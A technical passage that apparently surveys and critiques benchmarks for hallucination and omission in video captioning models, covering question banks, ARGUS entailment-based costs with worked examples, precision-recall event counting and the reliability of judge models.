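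GPT-5.1 kept about two thirds of its correct answers after the order of the stills had changed. It may often have relied on what usually happens, and so could also describe events in their usual order rather than their actual one. It may have kept some of the answers because it worked out the original order from the stills, which is sometimes possible. Eight of the 14 models never changed a correct answer on the order-sensitive world-knowledge questions, which are about whether the steps of a procedure are in the right order. A model that gives every video the same verdict would produce that result.

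In Yang and colleagues' data, accuracy on clean videos and accuracy on altered ones have a correlation of 0.978 across the 14 models, although the paper concludes that accuracy doesn't reliably carry over from clean videos to altered ones. The alterations are therefore more useful for finding out why a model fails than for ranking models.

### What a correct answer doesn't prove

Some questions can be answered without the video. Rawal and colleagues gave GPT-4o a subset of VideoHallucer as text only, and it got 32.52% of the question pairs right. If it could answer some pairs from the text and guessed on the rest, with a 25% chance of getting each pair right, it could answer about 10% of them, since 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25 is about 0.325. That is a small share overall, but in one subcategory about instructions it got 61.33%, which by the same calculation means it could answer nearly half. Careful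 filtering helps, as Yang and colleagues found when they used several language models to remove questions that need no video. On the remaining questions about what the video shows, the 14 models they tested scored between 26% and 31% from the text alone.

The question format also affects the score. In *VidHalluc* (2025), most models scored at least 20% higher on multiple-choice questions than on yes/no questions about the same action in the same video. The multiple-choice version put the true action next to a similar false one, so the model could compare them, whereas a model writing a caption is given no options to compare.

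Rawal and colleagues also object that a test can find only the errors its questions were written to check. A model could answer every question about the tacos correctly and still invent a second cook in its caption. The questions cannot detect omissions at all, because the question writer has already chosen what to mention.

An important objection to questioning the model directly is that it may confirm a fact when asked and still get it wrong when describing the video. LLaVA-OneVision-7B correctly confirmed that a clip showed one chameleon, then wrote a caption with two. The question supplied the animal and the number, so the model only had to check them against the frames. When writing the caption, it had to identify and count the animals itself.

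A model can also do worse on questions than in its captions, because a leading question can draw out a mistake that the model wouldn't make on its own. Of the five systems that Gong and colleagues tested, EVA had the worst score on the question benchmark VideoHallucer but the second-lowest hallucination score on the caption benchmark ARGUS. The two benchmarks use different videos, so this is only a hint. A direct test would turn each claim in a model's captions into a question and ask the same model about the same clip.

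Some benchmarks average the results for answering questions and describing videos, which hides the gap between the two. EventHallusion has 409 yes/no questions and 302 free descriptions, and *Mitigating Video Hallucinations* combines the results into one overall score. A model that improved at answering questions but got worse at describing videos could keep the same score.

Question tests are still worth running. Software can score a yes or no answer without a judge model, which makes it practical for a developer to repeat the test after every change to a model. The results are also fairly repeatable, with three runs of ELV-Halluc on four models giving similar scores. A test can also isolate an error that an overall score would hide. Across three families of models, ELV-Halluc accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.93 with Video-MME, a general test of video understanding, so the accuracy score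 adds little to Video-MME. The ratio for mixed-up events had a correlation of only 0.10 with Video-MME, but 0.74 with a test of locating events in time. Developers can use these tests to check whether a particular weakness has improved, but the scores don't predict how many errors a buyer should expect in a page of captions.

### Asking questions about the caption

*VCapsBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the questions to the caption instead. It has 5,677 clips of 4 to 16 seconds and 109,796 yes/no questions, about 19 per clip. The questions cover 21 dimensions, including actions, counts, positions, lighting and camera movement. The researchers chose these dimensions because they matter when captions are used to train video generators.

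Several models produced the questions, either directly from the videos or from detailed captions that other models had written. Gemini 1.5 merged duplicates and removed questions that had conflicting answers or had come up only once. Human reviewers then deleted bad questions and corrected wrong answers. The correct answer to most of the remaining questions is yes.

To test a model, the researchers ask it for a detailed description of each clip. A judge model receives the description and the questions, but not the video, and answers each question with yes, no or "unanswerable". It does this three times, and the researchers use the consensus. An answer that matches the correct one is positive, an answer that conflicts with it is negative, and "unanswerable" means that the caption doesn't cover the point. If P, N and U are the numbers of each, then

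- accuracy = P/(P + N + U)
- inconsistency rate = N/(P + N)
- coverage rate = (P + N)/(P + N + U).

For example, the table lists questions based on the eight facts about the marble-floor clip. The correct answer to each is yes. The answers in the table are based on Gemini 3.1 Pro's caption, which described two people squeezing and twisting the fabric.

| Question | Answer from the caption | Result |
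|---|---|---|
| Is there exactly one person? | No | Negative |
| Is the floor white marble? | Yes | Positive |
| Is there a dark, patterned fabric on the left? | Yes | Positive |
| Is there a green plastic bottle on the right? | Yes | Positive |
| Does someone sprinkle liquid on the cloth? | Unanswerable | Not covered |
| Does someone clean the tiled wall? | Unanswerable | Not covered |
| Does the bottle move out of view? | Yes | Positive |
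| Does the camera shift down to the hands and floor? | Yes | Positive |

Accuracy is 5/8, or 62.5%. The inconsistency rate is 1/6, or 16.7%, and the coverage rate is 6/8, or 75%. The remaining 25% is the omission rate for this list of questions. If the judge had to choose between yes and no, it would be guessing about the liquid and the wall, and an omission would count as a correct answer whenever it guessed right.

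Whether a failure counts as an error or an omission depends on the judge. A judge might reason that people twisting a cloth are not cleaning a wall, and answer no to the sixth question. The inconsistency rate would then rise to 2/7, or 28.6%, and coverage to 87.5%, while accuracy would stay at 62.5%. Accuracy always equals coverage × (1 − inconsistency), so only two of the three rates are independent.

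### Scores on VCapsBench and similar tests

The first four rows below come from Zhang and colleagues. The others come from *RefCaptioner* (2026), which introduces a captioning model of that name and tests it against other small open models.

| Model | Accuracy | Inconsistency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 14.6% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o | 63.1% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 61.2% | 16.0% | 72.9% |
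| LLaVA-Video-7B | 45.1% | 17.5% | 54.7% |
| RefCaptioner (8B) | 66.1% | 13.4% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.8% | 13.2% | 74.7% |
| MiniCPM-V4.5 | 60.4% | 12.5% | 69.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 54.0% | 12.5% | 61.8% |

The models differ far more in coverage than in inconsistency, so the accuracy ranking mostly shows which model mentions more of what the questions ask about. LLaVA-OneVision-2 was wrong less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the points it covered, but its accuracy was 20 points lower. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's coverage may be inflated, because Gemini captions were used to make the questions.

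The two groups of scores come from separate runs, and changing the judge can shift them considerably. On questions about actions, GPT-4o had an inconsistency rate of 19.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and 11.3% with GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked slightly ahead of GPT-4o on this measure with the Gemini judge, but slightly behind it with the GPT judge.

*RefCaptioner* reports results for larger 2026 models on its own benchmark, MRVBench, which has 2,172 short-answer questions about captions of 462 videos. GPT-5.4's captions scored 80.0% for correct answers and covered 92.3% of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scored 75.1% and covered 87.9%, and those of the open model Qwen3.6-27B scored 68.5% and covered 83.1%. If the first figure is a share of all the questions, GPT-5.4's captions gave wrong answers to about 13% of the questions they covered, compared with 15% for Gemini and 18% for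 Qwen. The task differed from ordinary captioning because the models also received reference images and had to cite them in the caption.

Open-ended questions can give the same model a much lower score. VidCapBench, by Chen and colleagues, has 10,644 questions about 643 videos and adds a fourth class for answers that are correct but incomplete. These count towards precision and coverage but not towards accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy was 63.1% on VCapsBench and 16.8% on VidCapBench. Its precision on VidCapBench was 57.4% and its coverage was 86.0%, so 49% of its answers (0.574 × 0.860) were at least partly correct. Most of those were incomplete, which yes/no questions can't detect.

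Chen and colleagues also checked whether a judge gives the same verdicts when it repeats the task. They had GPT-4o judge five models' captions three times on VDC, another caption benchmark, which has about 100 questions per video. Its verdicts were consistent for only 41% of the questions. GPT-4o's own captions led those of CogVLM2-Caption by 3.3 points on the full set, but by only 0.2 points on the consistent questions. So for VidCapBench, they separated the questions that a model can judge consistently from harder ones about motion and physical laws, which they leave to people. Scores on the automatic part varied between runs by 0.3 points or less for most models, compared with 1 to 2.7 points on VDC. However, the automatic score leaves out some of the hardest things to describe.

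### What the question bank misses

A fixed set of questions can't detect an invented detail that none of the questions cover. In the marble-floor example, the model loses one point for the second person but none for the squeezing and twisting. The earlier caption with all eight facts and 24 wrong guesses, which had an F1 of 0.40, would get 100% for accuracy and coverage and 0% for inconsistency, as long as the guesses didn't contradict the eight facts. VCapsBench includes some questions whose correct answer is no, and these catch particular inventions, but nobody can write one for everything a model might make up.

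Zhang and colleagues also started their questions from what models detected, and their filter removed any that had come up only once. The bank is therefore less likely to have a question about a detail that most models miss, which is exactly the kind of omission a test should find. A human reviewer who watches each clip before seeing the questions could add some of these details back.

The question bank also suits only one purpose. A test of audio description would need new questions, because a describer would rightly leave out most details about color grading and blur.

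Chen and colleagues describe the reverse procedure. A model turns each claim in the caption into a yes/no question, and a judge answers it from the video. This can catch the twisting, because the questions come from the caption. It takes more computation, because the judge has to process the video again for each question. It also can't find omissions, because a caption that never mentions the wall produces no question about it.

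## Comparing a description with a human one, sentence by sentence

A fixed bank of questions misses any invented detail that nobody wrote a question about. Comparing the whole caption with a human one avoids this, because it checks every sentence the model wrote. Older metrics compare the two texts by counting shared words, which works poorly for long descriptions. Khedia and colleagues point out that there are many defensible ways to describe ten seconds of footage, and that a valid paraphrase may share few words with the human caption.

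ARGUS, which Rawal and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, compares meanings instead. It relies on entailment: one text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "A boy in a green T-shirt stirs the pasta" entails "a child stirs the pasta" but not "a child stirs the pasta happily". A judge model checks each sentence of the tested model's caption against the human caption, which gives a hallucination cost. It then checks each sentence of the human caption against the tested model's caption, which gives an omission cost. Both costs run from 0% to 100%, and lower is better.

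### The videos and their captions

About half of the 500 videos last between 10 and 20 seconds, and 12% last a minute or more. Most are stock footage. The rest are mainly first-person recordings of everyday activities and YouTube clips of things like cooking, gaming and sports. Each video has one long caption. The caption for a clip of a chameleon on a branch describes the fork in the branch, the shape of the animal's snout, the gray dots on its skin, the limb it moves first and each change of color.

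Rawal and colleagues wrote the captions for 40 of the videos themselves. The others came from the VDC caption benchmark, where GPT-4o wrote the first drafts and people checked and corrected them. Most of the "human" captions therefore began as GPT-4o drafts, which matters because GPT-4o is also the default judge in ARGUS and one of the models it tests.

### Three labels for every sentence

The judge receives the two captions as text, without the video. For each sentence in the model's caption, it returns three labels:

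- the type: a summary, a visual description (such as the color of an object) or a dynamic action
- the verdict: entailed, contradictory or undetermined
- the evidence line: the sentence in the human caption that the verdict rests on, if there is one

If the model's caption says a woman is cooking, the verdict is "contradictory" when the human caption says a man is cooking and "undetermined" when it says "a person" is, and both verdicts count as hallucinations.

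The instructions are lenient in some ways. Rawal and colleagues tell the judge to accept synonyms, close color terms and attributes that anyone would assume, such as the large size of an airplane. The judge should also accept a sentence saying that the lighting stayed the same if the human caption doesn't mention lighting, on the grounds that the human would have mentioned a change.

In other ways they are strict. A verdict covers a whole sentence, so a sentence with four correct details and one unsupported detail fails. The same rule makes omission penalties high. One sentence in the chameleon caption says that the animal is reddish-brown, that its snout is sharply triangular and that the rest of its body is out of view. A description that mentions only the color is counted as omitting the whole sentence.

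### From labels to a cost

Next, software matches each sentence of the model's caption to a sentence of the human caption. The penalty for a match depends on the labels.

| Sentence in the model's caption | Cost of matching it to a human sentence |
|---|---|
| Contradictory or undetermined | 1, whichever sentence it is |
| Entailed summary or visual description | 0, whichever sentence it is |
| Entailed action | 0 if it is the evidence line, otherwise 1 |

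A description also incurs a penalty for telling events in the wrong order, but only for entailed actions, because the order of summaries and static details rarely matters. Each pair of actions in the opposite order from their matches in the human caption adds λ, which Rawal and colleagues set to 0.1.

The software then looks for the cheapest set of matches using dynamic programming, a method that builds the solution to a large problem from the solutions to smaller ones. It fills in a table with a row for each sentence of the model's caption and a column for each sentence of the human one. The entry D(i, j) is the lowest cost found for the first i sentences if the i-th is matched to human sentence j:

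D(i, j) = C(i, j) + min over k of [D(i − 1, k) + order penalty].

Here C(i, j) is the cost from the table above, and k is the previous sentence's match. The order penalty depends on all the earlier matches, so the software also records them. The caption's total cost is the smallest entry in the last row.

The search limits the damage when the judge picks the wrong evidence line. Suppose the judge accepts an invented event because a similar one occurs at the far end of the human caption. That mistake would put the event out of order with many correct actions. The search can instead move the event to a line where it fits the order, for a penalty of 1, the same as for an ordinary hallucination.

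With λ at 0.1, this lowers the total only if an action is out of order with more than ten others. That can't happen in a caption with 11 or fewer entailed actions, so the total there is the number of unsupported sentences plus 0.1 for each reversed pair. The models' captions average 234 tokens, so few can have more than 11 such actions, and a tester could usually get the same total by counting.

The last step divides the total by the highest cost the caption could have received, so that long captions don't score worse just for being long. If the caption has n sentences, of which d are entailed actions, the formula is

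hallucination cost = total cost / [(n − d) + λ × d(d − 1)/2] × 100%.

The first part of the divisor is the number of sentences that aren't entailed actions. The second is the order penalty for having all the entailed actions in reverse order.

### A worked example

One of the 500 videos is a pasta commercial. According to the human caption, a boy in a green T-shirt cuts open a packet, and a woman puts the cooked pasta on a plate and eats it. Suppose a model writes the following five sentences, in which the dog is invented.

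| Model's caption | Type | Verdict | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boy wears a green T-shirt. | Visual description | Entailed | 0 |
| He cuts open a packet. | Action | Entailed | 0 |
| A woman eats the pasta. | Action | Entailed | 0 |
| She puts the pasta on a plate. | Action | Entailed, but out of order with the eating | 0.1 |
| A dog watches from the doorway. | Visual description | Undetermined | 1 |

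The total is 1.1. With n = 5 and d = 3, the maximum is (5 − 3) + 0.1 × 3, or 2.3. The hallucination cost is 1.1/2.3, or 47.8%, although only one sentence in five describes something that didn't happen.

The reversed pair explains little of the difference, since the penalty would still be 43.5% without it. The main reason is that the divisor leaves out entailed actions, except for the small amount they could add by being in the wrong order. The penalty for a single invention therefore depends on what kind of true sentences appear with it.

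| The other four sentences, all true | Total | Maximum | Hallucination cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four visual descriptions | 1 | 5 | 20.0% |
| Two visual descriptions, two actions in order | 1 | 3.1 | 32.3% |
| One visual description, three actions in order | 1 | 2.3 | 43.5% |
| Four actions in order | 1 | 1.6 | 62.5% |

The hallucination cost differs from the share of false sentences and can rank two captions in the wrong order. A ten-sentence caption with two unsupported sentences, four correct visual descriptions and four correct actions in order has a hallucination cost of 2/6.6, or 30.3%. A caption with three unsupported sentences and seven correct visual descriptions gets 30.0%, which is slightly better. The formula therefore gives better scores to models that describe how things look than to models that describe what happens.

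A very short caption that describes two true actions in the wrong order gets a cost of 0.1 out of a possible 0.1, or 100%, the same percentage as a caption with nothing true in it. Repetition can also lower the cost, because each copy of a sentence that the judge accepts as a visual description adds 1 to the maximum and nothing to the total. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's caption for the chameleon clip, for example, contains the same sentence about the blurred background twice.

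For any caption with 21 or fewer entailed actions, the cost is at least as high as the share of unsupported sentences, so when the average cost is 41%, the average share is probably lower. Rawal and colleagues write on their project page that even the best models "still hallucinate ~40% of the time", but the formula doesn't support that claim. A tester who wants the share can calculate it from the same verdicts and report the number of reversed pairs separately.

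### Omission: the same procedure with the texts swapped

For the omission cost, a sentence in the human caption counts as omitted if the model's caption doesn't entail it. This includes sentences that the model's caption contradicts, so one misreading can raise both costs, as with the twisted cloth in the marble-floor clip.

The omission cost uses the same divisor, so it also tends to exceed the share of sentences missed. Suppose a human caption has eight sentences of each type and a model covers four of each. The model has missed 12 of 24 sentences, or 50%. If the four actions it covers are in order, its omission cost is 12/20.6, or 58.3%.

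### What early-2025 models scored

Rawal and colleagues tested 23 models, usually with 16 frames per video, and ran the commercial ones in February 2025. All of these models are now old, so the results reflect that period. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest hallucination cost, at 41%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had about 44%, the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro had 48% and Gemini 1.5 Flash had 58%. The open model InternVL2-4B had the highest, at 80%. Current models still make many errors on short clips. In the 2026 study by Khedia and colleagues, reviewers accepted 54.1% to 72.7% of clip summaries as written, depending on the model, though that measure isn't comparable with a cost per sentence.

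Most models had a higher omission cost than hallucination cost. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an omission cost of about 60%. Across the 23 models, the two costs had a correlation of 0.65, so models that invented less generally also left out less.

LLaVA-NeXT-Video (DPO) was an exception, with a hallucination cost of 45%, the lowest of any open model and close to GPT-4o's, but an omission cost of 85%. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The version without it had a hallucination cost of 59%. Rawal and colleagues suggest that the DPO version leaves out uncertain content. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that a model had a low hallucination cost and a high omission cost on ARGUS because it wrote short responses.

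As models improved, their mistakes about actions fell faster than their mistakes about visual details. Summary sentences added little to any model's error score, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o did slightly worse on them than some weaker models because they described motives, atmosphere and mood that the captions didn't support.

Larger models did better within most families. Hallucination fell by over 15% and omission by 5% from the 256-million-parameter version of SmolVLM2 to the 2-billion-parameter version. InternVL2 got worse on both measures from 1 billion to 4 billion parameters, but at 8 billion it did roughly as well as at 1 billion. Rawal and colleagues could not explain this.

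An experiment on 50 of the clips raised the number of frames from 2 to 64. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved by about 10% on both hallucination and omission. SmolVLM2 improved by 12.4% on hallucination but only 1.8% on omission. MiniCPM-V-2.6 hallucinated more at first and then returned to about its starting level, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved and then got worse again at 64 frames. More frames give a model more to report, but also more to misread or summarize loosely.

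The costs are less stable than the models' ranking. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and MiniCPM-V-2.6 both had hallucination costs below 50% on the full set, but about 62% and 69% on a random 50 clips used to test different prompts. The choice of clips alone seems unlikely to explain gaps that large, so some other setting may have differed. When Gong and colleagues ran the full benchmark in 2026, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a hallucination cost of 51.2%, close to the original result. In that run, the hallucination costs of five open systems ranged from 51% to 66%, but their omission costs all fell between 81.6% and 83.6%. The references are long, and a human sentence counts only if the model covers all of it, so most human sentences probably fail whichever of these systems wrote the caption.

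### True details that the human caption leaves out

ARGUS can count a true detail as a hallucination, as in the earlier wall clock example, and the two texts alone don't show when this has happened. For the pasta commercial, Gemini 2.0 Flash described several shots of a woman in a car. The human caption doesn't mention a car, so ARGUS counts the sentence as a hallucination whether or not the video shows one.

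Rawal and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give the example of a flower in the background. They also found that about two thirds of the hallucinations in ARGUS are undetermined rather than contradictory, and that this share rises as models improve. They conclude that models mostly fabricate content rather than contradict the video. But an undetermined sentence may be true, so these numbers could partly reflect better models noticing more than the human writers recorded. As models improve, their hallucination cost also depends more on undetermined verdicts, which the method is least able to check.

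Other researchers handle extra details differently. *video-SALMONN 2* (2025), which scores events rather than sentences, also counts an event as a hallucination if it is missing from the reference list. In *Frames2LoRA* (2026), the judge doesn't penalize extra details unless they contradict the reference. A model can therefore mention the flower without penalty, but it can also add a woman in a car to any video whose reference doesn't rule her out.

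Neither rule can separate true additions from false ones, because that requires checking them against the video. But the three verdicts identify which sentences are undetermined, so a person or a judge model with access to the video could check only those.

### How far people agreed with the verdicts

Rawal and colleagues asked 26 graduate students to watch some of the videos and say whether they agreed with the judge's verdict on each sentence. The students reviewed 3.54 clips each on average, and on the average clip they agreed with 91.26% of the verdicts. Because they could see the video, they could also catch verdicts that were wrong because the human caption had left something out.

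The students disagreed with about 8.8% of all verdicts. The judge had called a sentence a hallucination when the student considered it correct in about 8.0% of all verdicts, including 6.6% that concerned visual descriptions. The judge had accepted a sentence that the student considered false in only 0.8%.

Rawal and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a sentence the judge accepts is then very likely true. That is a fair reading for deciding which sentences to trust, but a less reassuring one for measuring how often a model hallucinates. If the judge flagged 40% of the sentences in the study, the students overturned 8 of every 40 hallucination verdicts, or one in five. Gemini 2.0 Flash leads GPT-4o by 3 points, and these false alarms could create or hide a gap of that size if one model mentions more background detail than the other.

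The students also saw the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree. A stricter test would have people label the sentences before seeing its verdict.

### Why agreement on rankings is not enough

GPT-4o might favor its own captions, so Rawal and colleagues repeated the scoring on 50 clips with DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 as judges. Their rankings of the models correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.92 to 0.97, and the lowest correlation between any two judges was 0.86. This is good evidence that the broad order of the models doesn't depend on one judge, so a tester can use a free open model as the judge.

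A high correlation between two judges' scores doesn't show that their individual verdicts are right. Suppose one judge flags 20, 30 and 40 of every hundred sentences from three models as hallucinations, and another flags 40, 60 and 80. The correlation is 1, but the second judge flags twice as many sentences, and the two must disagree on at least 20 in every hundred. Even if both flag 40 of the same hundred sentences, they may flag different ones. The hallucination costs in ARGUS range from 41% to 80%, and judges can easily agree on the order of models that far apart while disagreeing about which of two close models is better.

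All five judges also read the same human captions. If a caption leaves out the flower, five careful judges will agree that the flower is undetermined, which is wrong about the video. Changing the judge also doesn't remove any advantage GPT-4o gets from having drafted most of the captions.

The same weakness affects an experiment on whether models can recognize their own mistakes. Rawal and colleagues turned each sentence of the models' captions for 50 videos into a true-or-false question and put it to the model that had written it, along with the video. More accurate answers tended to go with a lower hallucination cost, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.48). They conclude that checking a statement and writing a description are partly separate abilities. However, they used the judge's verdicts both to calculate the cost and to mark the answers. If a model correctly mentions the flower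 and then correctly confirms it, its cost rises and its answer is marked wrong, because the reference omits the flower. Such cases push the correlation further below zero, so the real link between the two abilities may be weaker than −0.48 suggests.

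## Counting events and facts for precision and recall

In ARGUS, one wrong detail makes a whole sentence fail. Other tests avoid this by breaking the model's description and the human one into smaller units, such as events, objects or single facts, and checking each unit against the other description. Checking the model's units gives precision, and checking the human's gives recall.

### Two texts and two counts

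An early version of this method is AutoDQ (automatic description quality). Wang, Yuan and colleagues developed it at ByteDance while building the Tarsier family of video models (*Tarsier*, 2024). GPT-3.5 Turbo separately lists the events in the human description and the video model's description, then decides whether each event is entailed by the other description. It receives only the descriptions, not the video.

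Suppose a model's description contains eight events and the human description supports six of them. The human description contains ten events and the model's text covers five. Then

P = 6/8 = 0.75, R = 5/10 = 0.50

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.50 / (0.75 + 0.50) = 0.60.

The marble-floor example used one count of matches for both precision and recall. Here the counts are six and five, because two texts can divide the same content differently. If "she washes and dries the cup" is one event in the human description but two in the model's, two supported claims cover one reference event.

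The clips come from DREAM-1K, which Wang and colleagues built for the purpose. It has 200 clips each from live-action films, animated films, stock footage, YouTube and TikTok-style short videos. The clips last 8.9 seconds on average, and the human descriptions average 59 words and 6.3 events. Every clip has at least one event that nobody could identify reliably from a single frame.

GPT-4o had the highest F1 of the commercial models, at 39.2%, with a precision of 43.4% and a recall of 35.7%. Gemini 1.5 Pro had an F1 of 36.2%, and the researchers' own model, Tarsier-34B, had 36.3%. Scores generally fell as clips had more events, more subjects or more shots.

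Annotators also compared pairs of descriptions for 300 of the clips without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred Tarsier-34B on 150 clips and GPT-4V, whose F1 was 1.9 points lower, on 113. When the other model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, they preferred Tarsier-34B on 84 clips and Gemini on 104, and called the other 112 equal. Wang and colleagues write that the human results align with the automatic ones, but the two rank Tarsier-34B and Gemini in opposite orders. Both results are consistent with a tie, since annotators' preferences between two equally good models would split at least this unevenly about one time in six.

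### What each measure rewards on its own

If a test measures only precision, a model can score well by saying little. On Vript-HAL, the hallucination test in *Vript*, the image model BLIP2 had a precision of 77.9%, slightly above GPT-4V's 77.3%, but its recall was 2.5%, compared with 36.2% for GPT-4V. The paper's own captioning model had a precision of 79.1% and a recall of 26.8% when it described each video as a whole. When it described five scenes separately, recall rose to 57.5% and precision fell to 71.4%.

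Longer captions tend to score higher when a benchmark measures only recall. *AVSCap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports only recall on its benchmark, AVSCapBench, which has 1,226 videos with sound, each 30 to 120 seconds long. GPT-5 split the human captions into visual events, audio events and joint events, which link something visible to its sound, such as a falling hammer and the sound it makes on impact. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged whether each model's caption covered these events. Gemini 3 Pro's captions covered 60.4% of the visual events, 71.3% of the audio events and 48.9% of the joint events. Audio coverage was high because of speech, at 79.8%, compared with 39.5% for music and 27.8% for sound effects.

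The researchers' own small model, AVSCap-7B, covered 60.4% of all events, nearly as many as Gemini 3 Pro (61.0%), and it covered more of the joint events than Gemini did (57.7%). Its training rewarded it for covering the speech and joint events in reference captions and for keeping captions within a wide range of lengths. Neither these rewards nor the benchmark score penalizes invented events. A caption with 20 false events added would score the same, so the near tie is no evidence that the small model is as accurate as Gemini.

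*What Is a Good Caption?* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) separates errors from omissions more clearly. Its benchmark, CAPability, has nearly 11,000 images and videos and covers 12 aspects of a caption, four of them tested on video. Listing everything on screen is impractical, so each item has a single annotated element, such as one event, usually picked at random from lists that several models produced. As in VCapsBench, a judge model marks whether the caption describes the element correctly, describes it incorrectly or doesn't mention it. Precision is the percentage of captions mentioning the element that describe it correctly, and recall is the percentage of all captions that do so. The table gives GPT-4o's results on video.

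| Element | Captions that mention it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 44.5% | 92.1% | 41.0% |
| Action | 93.4% | 54.9% | 51.3% |
| Camera movement | 99.4% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Number of objects | 29.4% | 96.4% | 28.3% |

GPT-4o's F1 scores for events and actions are close (56.7% and 53.1%), but it usually left the event out, whereas it nearly always mentioned the action and was often wrong about it. A longer caption might help with events but would do little for camera movement, which almost every caption already mentioned.

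Liu and colleagues also turned the annotations into questions for the models. GPT-4o answered 78.6% of the event questions correctly, but its captions had omitted or misdescribed 51.7% of those events. They call this "know but cannot tell". Some correct answers may have been guesses, so the true gap could be smaller.

Like a fixed question bank, CAPability's precision metric can miss invented events, because it penalizes an event only if it conflicts with the one annotated element. CAPability takes its event clips from DREAM-1K, where GPT-4o had similar recall (35.7%) but less than half the precision (43.4%). DREAM-1K counts every event in the caption that a 59-word human description doesn't support against precision, so it detects more invented events but also penalizes more true details.

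### Inserting an event that doesn't belong

NOAH, the benchmark of spliced videos, also counts events. Lee and colleagues started with 1,000 videos from ActivityNet-Captions, a dataset in which people described each event. For each video they picked three clips from other videos, one very similar in content, one moderately similar and one very different. They inserted each clip in turn at the start, middle and end, making nine versions of every video. The edited videos average 199 seconds and about six annotated events.

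GPT-4o acted as the judge, splitting each caption into events and comparing them with the annotated list. NOAH reports the results at two levels. The caption-level rate is the share of captions with at least one invented or omitted event. The event-level rate is the share of a caption's events that are invented, or the share of real events that the caption omits, averaged over all captions.

| Model | Captions with an invention | Invented events | Captions with an omission | Original events omitted | Inserted events omitted |
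|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.2% | 9.7% | 56.8% | 15.3% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 13.6% | 86.4% | 26.3% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.0% | 22.3% | 92.8% | 37.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 70.5% | 24.7% | 93.5% | 39.3% | 34.4% |
| Video-LLaVA | 76.6% | 52.4% | 99.9% | 78.2% | 85.9% |

Lee and colleagues write that the two commercial models "still hallucinate and omit nearly half of the events". Nearly half is roughly the share of Gemini's captions that contain an error, but Gemini invented about one in ten events and omitted about one in six. Anyone deciding whether captions can be published unchecked needs the caption-level rate, while the event-level rate is more useful for estimating how much correction the captions need.

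The effect of the foreign clip's position and its similarity to the rest of the video depended on the model. Video-LLaVA invented more and omitted more of the original events when the clip came at the end, and was more likely to leave out the clip itself when it came at the start or in the middle. LLaVA-OneVision was sensitive to similarity, and it invented more, omitted more and often left out the foreign clip when that clip closely resembled the rest of the video.

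This last result fits poorly with the idea that models drop events to keep a story coherent, because a similar clip disrupts the story least. LLaVA-OneVision may instead have merged the clip with the events around it.

More frames did not always make a model more likely to mention the inserted event. Going from 8 frames to 64 cut mPLUG-Owl3's omission rate from 57.2% to 33.6%, but LLaVA-NeXT-Video's stayed at about 75%. LLaVA-OneVision's rate fell from 43.8% to 38.0% at 16 frames, then rose to 41.7% at 32.

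NOAH also has paired yes/no questions. As in CAPability, a model can recognize an event when asked about it and still leave it out of a caption. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 97.0% on questions about whether an event was present, but its captions left out 35.1% of the inserted events. GPT-4o scored 70.3% on the same questions but only 14.8% on questions about the order of events.

The choice of judge affected close comparisons. When Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced GPT-4o as the judge, 41.4% of GPT-4o's captions contained an invented event, compared with 47.8% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, which reverses the order in the table.

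### How to cut a text into units

If a video shows a woman in a blue coat opening a door, the caption "a woman in a red coat opens the door" has a precision of 0 when scored as a single sentence, but 3/4 when split into four facts (a woman, a coat, its color, the opening of the door). NOAH's judge would probably accept the caption, because its instructions exclude minor attributes such as color and clothing, along with static background and on-screen text.

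NOAH's rules are lenient about omissions too. If an annotated event contains several actions, a caption covers the event by mentioning any one of them, so "A person wipes, measures, and rolls paper" counts as covered if the caption mentions only the wiping. An event that the caption mentions but gets wrong counts as a hallucination, not an omission, which avoids penalizing one misreading twice. These choices are reasonable, but they partly explain NOAH's low event-level rates.

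Vript-HAL uses the smallest units, single nouns and verbs. Software extracts them from the model's caption and the reference caption, and counts two words as a match if their meanings are similar enough. This takes little computation, but it gives "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" the same score because they contain the same words. Several words in a long caption can also match one word in the reference. On another dataset with very short references, this gave the *Vript* researchers' model an impossible recall of 139.5%.

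The type of unit can also favor one model over another. Zhong, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *OwlCap* that Tarsier, which was trained on captions about actions, does well on DREAM-1K, while AuroraCap does better on VDC, which emphasizes static detail. They trained a model with a reward based on matching small units in both directions, and the model improved on both tests.

*OmniCapBench* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, skips the splitting step by having the model fill in a structured record instead of writing prose. The record lists the people, objects and scenes, then the sounds with their start and end times, then the shots, each linked to whatever is seen or heard in it. Fixed rules remove impossible entries, such as a shot that ends before it starts. Software matches shots and sounds to the human-audited reference by time, and a language model helps to match the rest. A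 judge model then compares the descriptions in each matched pair. For people, objects, scenes and the actions within a shot, it checks the record against the reference and the reference against the record.

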